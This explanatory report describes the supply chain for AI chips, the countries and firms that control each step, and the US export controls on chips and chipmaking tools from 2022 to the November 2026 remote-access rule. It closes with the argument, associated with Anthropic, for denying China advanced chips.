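# Chips, chipmaking tools and cybersecurity as means of keeping democracies ahead in AI

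## How AI chips are made and which countries control each step

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in modern artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the most advanced of these chips, the memory used beside them and the machines that produce both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the US government has worked since 2018 to tighten control over which advanced semiconductors China can obtain. Governments, AI laboratories and policy analysts disagree over whether such restrictions can keep democracies ahead of China in AI, and whether democracies should aim for a lead. Much of the disagreement depends on which companies make these products and where.

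### What an AI chip does, and why one is not enough

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model gives good answers. When someone types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer of weights. It repeats this process for every word, or piece of a word, in the answer. A general-purpose processor does these calculations a few at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them at once. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still used by analysts as a unit of computing power, performs roughly 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

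Large models need many chips because of both memory and training time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 13 of them to hold one copy. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years at full speed, so finishing in three months would require about 13,000 of them. In practice, chips run well below full speed during training, so the true number is higher.

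Serving customers takes chips too, since each question occupies some of them until the answer is finished. Researchers also need chips for experiments to find better methods, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS reports that these methods halve the compute (computing power) needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, but advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute.

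The best guess of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, is that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The chips in an earlier Epoch AI count, equivalent to just over 15 million H100s, would need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

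### One chip from drawing to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, including the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, and owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, mostly from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and send the finished design to a manufacturer. AMD works the same way. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through partners such as Broadcom. Epoch AI expected sales to outside customers, including Anthropic, to begin in 2026. Amazon has its Trainium line, and Huawei designs the Ascend series in China.

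The manufacturer prints the design onto a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine does this by projecting the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, 13.5 nanometres), which is very hard to make. According to Gideon Lewis-Kraus in the *New Yorker*, as relayed by the newsletter Programmable Mutter, lasers strike droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, turning the tin into a plasma fifty times hotter than the sun's surface, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss gather the light it emits, while a constant stream of hydrogen keeps stray tin off the mirrors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds these machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with 193-nanometre light, come from ASML and from Nikon in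 Japan. A factory that has only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more waste.

Lithography is one of many steps in making a chip. Between exposures, other machines lay down films a few atoms thick, etch away what the pattern leaves unprotected, implant charged atoms, polish the surface and look for defects. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell most of this equipment. A wafer goes through these steps repeatedly to build up dozens of layers, which takes about three months.

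TSMC in Taiwan makes Blackwell, using a process that the industry calls 4-nanometre, a label for a generation of technology that no longer measures anything on the chip. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, put TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 per cent, against 5.9 for Samsung and 5.4 for China's SMIC, in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). It also reported that AI orders were filling TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines. For the third quarter, Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, cites Counterpoint Research's figures of 75 per cent for TSMC, about 6.4 for Samsung and about 5 for SMIC. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC's share to be only 44 per cent in 2026, but he measures a wider market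 that includes companies making chips of their own design.

These percentages include parts for cars, televisions and phones as well as the most advanced chips, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI processors. Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at the newest 2-nanometre generation, though neither has taken the bulk of AI orders. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), while TechInsights expected TSMC's first in the third quarter.

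The finished processor would sit idle much of the time if it got its data from ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this by stacking memory chips and placing them right next to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their rounded market shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent for SK Hynix and 33 per cent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 per cent for the American firm Micron.

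Advanced packaging is the separate manufacturing step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts the chips side by side on a thin wafer that wires them together. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. Two Taiwanese packaging companies, ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, have taken overflow orders for AI chips, according to the trade outlet SemiMedia. After packaging, assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan or Dell and Supermicro of the United States build the processors into servers for data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. It finds that Google had the most because of its own TPUs.

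| Step | Main suppliers | Number | Position or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (United States); Huawei (China) | Five large ones | Nvidia sells the most; Google owns the most compute (Epoch AI, end of 2025) |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | One | 100% |
| 193 nm DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | Two | ASML far ahead |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Four large ones | Each leads in different kinds of machine |
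| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States); SMIC (China) a step behind | Three at the leading edge | All foundry work, Q3 2026: TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, SMIC 5% (Lahiri) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | Three | Q2 2026: 50%, 33%, 18% (Counterpoint Research) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE with SPIL (Taiwan) | A few | TSMC largest for AI chips |
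| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (United States) | Many | Foxconn the largest assembler |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (United States) | Five very large owners | 71% of AI compute, Q4 2025 (Epoch AI) |

### Whose chain it is

Most of this chain lies outside the United States. American companies lead in design and data centres and share the business in tools and memory, but the only EUV machines are Dutch, and Taiwan and South Korea do most of the advanced manufacturing. Some of that manufacturing is moving abroad. Lahiri reports that TSMC's plant in Arizona already makes Blackwell chips, and the company has committed $265 billion to its American expansion. UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* (2026), citing the *Taipei Times*, reports that the Arizona plant began commercial 4-nanometre production at the end of 2024 and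 that 3-nanometre production should begin there in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has also built in Kumamoto in Japan, is building in Dresden in Germany, and runs a factory in Nanjing. The governments of the United States, Japan, Germany and China gave TSMC a record US$5.1 billion in subsidies in the first nine months of 2026.

Writers in this debate usually use "democratic states" to mean the United States and the allies that control part of the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), along with Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. The group has no clear boundary. CNAS wants the frontier of AI training to stay in the United States and among its "closest allies", and speaks of "trusted democratic technologies", but its priority partners include Brazil, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The last two are monarchies, and CNAS itself worries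 that non-democratic countries with money and spare electricity could overtake American computing capacity.

American law also groups countries by criteria other than democracy. The most relevant group here, D:5, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A rule of 19 November 2026 adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because chips might pass through them to China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule therefore affects countries that elect their governments, such as Brazil and Indonesia.

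### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by one or a few suppliers that others cannot quickly replace. Having few suppliers does not by itself create a chokepoint, because high prices normally attract more. But newcomers to chipmaking need years of practice and tacit knowledge (skill that engineers have but manuals don't contain), and they depend on other suppliers that have few competitors.

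EUV lithography meets all of these conditions. Lewis-Kraus writes that making the process work even once took decades of research, and ASML's customers rely on it running almost faultlessly around the clock. A rival with a complete set of drawings would still need Zeiss's mirrors and the people who know how to keep the machine running.

Rakesh Kumar, an engineer who wrote *Chip Age*, told War on the Rocks that specialisation, endless small improvements and capital cost have left only two or three advanced chip manufacturers. Huawei's conduct is good evidence of how much this step matters. Huawei can design an AI chip but has no factory at home equal to TSMC's, and it reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make some 2 million chiplets (the small dies from which a larger processor is assembled) for its Ascend 910, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China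 Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. TSMC stopped production when it found out.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has only three suppliers, all of which use American tools. But the barrier looks lower than in lithography, and a determined company can learn to make HBM. Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM within a year, from 15 to 33 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research, though it was already an experienced maker. China's CXMT went from 4 to 10 per cent of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built. But that doesn't prove CXMT can stack DRAM to the standard AI chips demand.

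The remaining tools are a chokepoint only if the United States and Japan act together, because for many kinds of machine, a customer refused by an American firm could buy from a Japanese one. Export controls are easier to enforce on these tools than on chips, which come in the millions and fit in a suitcase. CSIS points out that manufacturers make few of these machines, and that they are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain.

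Packaging is a weaker chokepoint. TSMC has been short of capacity, but the overflow to ASE and SPIL suggests that other experienced firms can do at least part of the work. In design, software is a bigger barrier than circuits. Kumar says programmers have written years of code for Nvidia's CUDA platform and are reluctant to rewrite it, but he expects this barrier to weaken as AI gets better at moving code between chips. Servers and data centres are not chokepoints in themselves, because any country with land, power and money can build them if it can get the chips. The leverage over a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, comes from the American agreement to let in 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

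Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to escape it or build their own. Programmable Mutter describes this as a security dilemma, in which each country's effort to protect itself makes its rivals feel less safe, and they respond in kind. It argues that China built up its own controls, especially on rare earths, because its leaders believed the United States could threaten them through global networks and they had no way to respond. It also argues that the resulting Chinese institutions closely resemble American ones.

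It is unclear from history how well such pressure works. Kumar argues that denying chips to the Soviet Union crippled its precision weapons and lost it the Cold War, though that is a lot to attribute to one policy. CSIS rejects the comparison, since much Cold War technology was bulky and slow to change, and the Soviet Union traded little with America beyond grain. China, by contrast, is a major chip producer with supply chains that run through every country in the table.

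### How American law reaches a Dutch or Taiwanese company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Exporters need a licence to ship certain goods, depending on what the product is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For AI chips, the main criterion is performance. The "bans" reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the American restrictions on HBM in these terms.

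The Entity List applies export controls to named organisations. Exports to a listed company need a licence, which BIS usually refuses, even for goods that others in the same country can buy freely. Huawei was listed in 2019, and BIS added 140 companies on 2 December 2024 (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*).

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls beyond the United States. Without it they would have little effect, because many of the factories are abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a product made entirely outside the United States falls under American export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a direct product. Whether the seller then needs a licence depends on the same tests of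 product, destination, user and use, and BIS says that not all such transactions require one.

Samsung makes its memory in South Korea, but its plants use American chipmaking tools that are the direct product of American technology, so BIS can require a licence before Samsung sells HBM to a Chinese buyer. The same reasoning covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese designers. Foreign foundries need a BIS licence to ship any chips to one group of Entity List companies, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 BIS added further versions of this foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, along with the HBM controls.

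If TSMC, a Taiwanese company, ignored an American regulator, it would risk fines and the loss of American machines, spare parts and design software, without which its factories could not run for long. The rule works on the foundries because they depend on tools the United States controls.

ASML's EUV light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and American law can cover a foreign product when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. But the Dutch government also licenses ASML's exports under its own law, and EUV machines have stayed out of China because the Dutch, under American pressure, have refused to license them. When BIS extended the direct product rule to equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Washington therefore depends on allied governments to control exports of the most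 important machines.

Morrison Foerster reports that, as of 19 November 2026, BIS still applies the direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide, and its new rule gives foundries more to check. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip designed by a company BIS has not approved is a restricted data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule is meant to catch customers like Huawei's shell companies at TSMC.

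## American rules on AI chip exports, 2022 to 2026

The November 2026 rule is the latest in a series that began on 7 October 2022. Until early 2025, each new rule mostly closed gaps that chip designers and Chinese buyers had found in the previous one. Since then, the Trump administration has loosened some controls and tightened others, sometimes within months.

### The first limits and the chips that fitted under them

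The October 2022 controls were the biggest change in decades in American policy on technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. They required licences for advanced chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts bound for China, and restricted the help that Americans anywhere in the world could give Chinese chipmakers. A chip needed a licence if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The rule included data exchange because the chips in a large training run must constantly share results.

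For China, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the same processing performance but a slower connection between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. The rule therefore made large training runs somewhat less efficient for Chinese laboratories and probably had little other effect.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. The new rule ignored connection speed and used TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed below 4,800 TPP. Exporters of chips in a "gray zone" just under the main limits had to notify BIS before shipping, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

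In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to places such as Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia because it had seen Chinese organisations getting restricted products through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rule also covered any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid it by putting its data centre in Malaysia.

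### How the rules rate a chip

The regulations define TPP by a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count both operations in the speeds they publish, so in practice TPP is the published speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length.

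Nvidia's data sheet gives the H200 a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. BIS doesn't count skipped operations, so the relevant speed is about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip does twice as many 8-bit operations a second.

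The same calculation gives the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, does about 2,250 trillion operations a second in Nvidia's standard eight-chip server, so its TPP is about 36,000. The version in Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks reaches about 40,000.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2023 limit (TPP 4,800) | January 2026 ceiling (TPP under 21,000, bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s) |
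|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | 3.3 times the limit | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | 6,000 | 4.4 times the limit | Just below both |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 times the limit | Above both |

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Below those limits, the seller must give prior notification if the chip has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and a density of about 2.9. It therefore fell outside both sets of limits, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

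TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. Bandwidth matters most when a company runs a model it has already trained, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each piece of the answer. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but slightly more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but fairly good for answering users' questions.

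### The Diffusion Framework

The 2023 rule listed the countries where chips needed a licence. A buyer anywhere else could order as many as it liked unless its parent company was Chinese, and some of those chips could then reach China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups with different terms.

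Eighteen allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could import unlimited quantities, as long as the buyer had no parent company in an embargoed country. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, as did their companies abroad. Every other country got a quota. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts the default at 790 million TPP, with up to twice as much for governments that gave Washington security commitments. Each country's default quota equals about 50,000 H200 chips.

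This middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Small orders didn't count towards the quota. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies could also apply for a special status that let them build larger data centres. American cloud companies with this status had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

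That week BIS also published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which introduced the presumption foundries must apply to advanced chips from unapproved designers.

Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Days before, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The later agreement on the Abu Dhabi campus allows for about ten times as many chips every year as the United Arab Emirates' entire default quota under the rule.

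When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It told chip suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre was training models for Chinese companies. But the rule's replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, according to Reuters, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

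### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS left the 2023 limits unchanged and instead used its power to inform a company that a particular product needs a licence. The requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia reported that the government said it was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

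The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences, and in August Trump confirmed a deal to give the government 15 per cent of the company's revenue from H20 sales in China.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence because its TPP is far above the limit of 4,800, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.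 The MI325X is less than one per cent below the TPP ceiling, which suggests that officials set the ceiling to fit products they had already decided to allow. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are still above the ceiling.

Sellers and buyers have to meet several conditions, which the rule's text in the Federal Register and the law firm Pillsbury describe:

- **Supply:** the exporter must certify that American customers can get enough of the chip, and that the order won't take foundry capacity away from chips of the same or a newer generation for American users.
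- **Volume:** total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before export. It can test a representative sample, and no company from an embargoed country may control it.
- **Customer checks:** the Chinese buyer must keep the chips physically secure, screen its own customers and stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The existing bans on military users still apply.

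The government's 25 per cent share comes from a separate measure, a 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 on imports of a narrow class of chips that includes the H200. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but because of the testing condition, chips for China must first pass through the United States, where the tariff is due on arrival. The chips are probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

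The volume condition still lets a product that sells well in America go to China in large numbers. The cap also applies to each product separately, so it doesn't limit the total computing power that China can buy. But American demand for a chip falls as newer ones replace it, and the permitted sales to China should then fall too. Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

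### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The 2023 rule had required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but the Diffusion Rule rewrote that part of the regulations. When the government decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could therefore argue that the older requirement had lapsed as well.

BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026. Its guidance confirmed that subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country still need a licence, wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The law firm describes the guidance as clearing up an ambiguity, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes it as closing a gap that the administration had left open for a year, and says it is unclear how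 many chips went through in that time.

Both accounts can be right. Lawyers had noted in May 2025 that BIS hadn't announced a change to the older controls, so cautious exporters would have kept applying for licences, but less cautious ones had an excuse not to. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it didn't address Chinese companies that rented computing power from foreign owners without buying chips.

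### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim rule, meaning that it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. In the same document, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and went back to naming the countries where chips need a licence.

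The 2023 list now also includes Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. BIS will consider how well each of these countries enforces its own export controls when deciding on licences. Companies there with an American parent don't need a licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and customers. The United Arab Emirates, which the 2023 rule already covered, gets an exception for transactions among approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

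The new rule's larger change concerns rented computing power. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the seller knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H200s or 330 B200s. At full speed, 750 H200s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

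BIS wrote several provisions to stop companies from avoiding the limit:

- Data centres that share their workload count as one, so an operator can't divide a Chinese customer's chips among connected sites.
- The limit also applies to indirect access, for example through a company in another country that trains a model for a Chinese one.
- The seller must get information about the data centre's customers and their owners. If the operator can't or won't provide it, the seller has to assume that the sale is a prohibited one.
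- If a data centre starts selling this much computing power to Chinese companies after it has installed the chips, its operator needs a licence.
- Data centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would be of limited use for training one large model but could work for answering users' questions, which companies can divide among many separate groups of chips.

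WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the November limit "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the two numbers measure different things. The Diffusion Rule's allowance was for one buyer's imports in a year, and Chinese-owned buyers faced a presumption of denial. The November limit applies only to computing power for companies from embargoed countries, so it doesn't restrict the size of a data centre without such customers.

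WilmerHale raises more serious legal doubts. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any product, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over rented computing power but has not become law. BIS now tries to reach the same result by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" that needs a licence. This argument is stronger for new shipments, where a physical product crosses a border, than for chips that a foreign company lawfully bought years ago. WilmerHale also notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

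BIS also claims that part of this was always illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as treating chips as shipped "for" a Chinese company if they go to a data centre where that company uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that made such shipments to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

A scandal at Nvidia partly explains the rule's timing. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Investigators have not proved either allegation. BIS put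 Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in the week after the rule took effect, and members of both parties called for stricter controls.

The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since lawyers had expected a rule on remote access for some time. The administration was also divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more hawkish (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules like this, which may somewhat encourage companies hoping for generous treatment of their licence applications.

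### Bills in Congress and the Shenzhen meeting

A president can change all of these rules without Congress, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. Several bills would limit that freedom or give BIS clearer powers, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the closest to passing. As introduced in the House, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences to export chips to China, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. The president could veto a joint resolution, and Congress could override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The notification might still matter, because it would make licences public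 before the chips left the country.

Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the annual defence act. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. The package also includes the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools. Both chambers still have to pass the defence act, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

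The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It is not among the three bills that Eastland lists, so the November rule may have to stand without it. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they could go to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and lawmakers removed it from the defence act in 2025. The supply and volume conditions on H200 licences serve part of the same purpose, although BIS can change them at any time.

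Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. The meeting led to a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI, without details, but no change to the chip rules. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

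Trump was less definite about future sales. He said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he said China would then make its own. He told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once Nvidia has a newer product, according to JawaPos' *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026), which cites Reuters. This would require raising the January 2026 ceiling, since the B200, a Blackwell chip, has 1.7 times the permitted total processing performance (TPP).

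## The case for denying chips and tools to China and guarding models

The strongest opponents of selling China even "older chips" want democratic states to keep a long lead in AI by denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and by stopping Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have set out this position most fully. The idea began in Washington, before Anthropic had released a product.

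### From two generations to "as large of a lead as possible"

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the idea of a fixed gap in September 2022. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies depend on advanced chips. Under a fixed gap, China can advance as long as America does too, but Sullivan's goal gives Washington a reason to hold China back in absolute terms. The first chip controls followed three weeks later.

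One original reason for denying China chips and tools was that they could directly strengthen its military, as the interviewer recalls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Amodei's argument is about AI as a whole. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain and slow their rivals' access to it. The coalition would then draw in other countries, using the resulting military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot.

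Three months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025) that the controls now mattered more. He thought the outcome depended on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, China and the United States would both have extremely powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a while, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

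Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, used Sullivan's phrase almost word for word in his Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025). After Trump allowed H200 sales, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*.

### A coalition that shares chips

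Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the coalition most fully. Members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely with each other and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other with AI, and spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by harmonising drug approval so that new medicines reach patients sooner. As first steps, he supports the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip licences, and he wants allied governments to consider similar laws.

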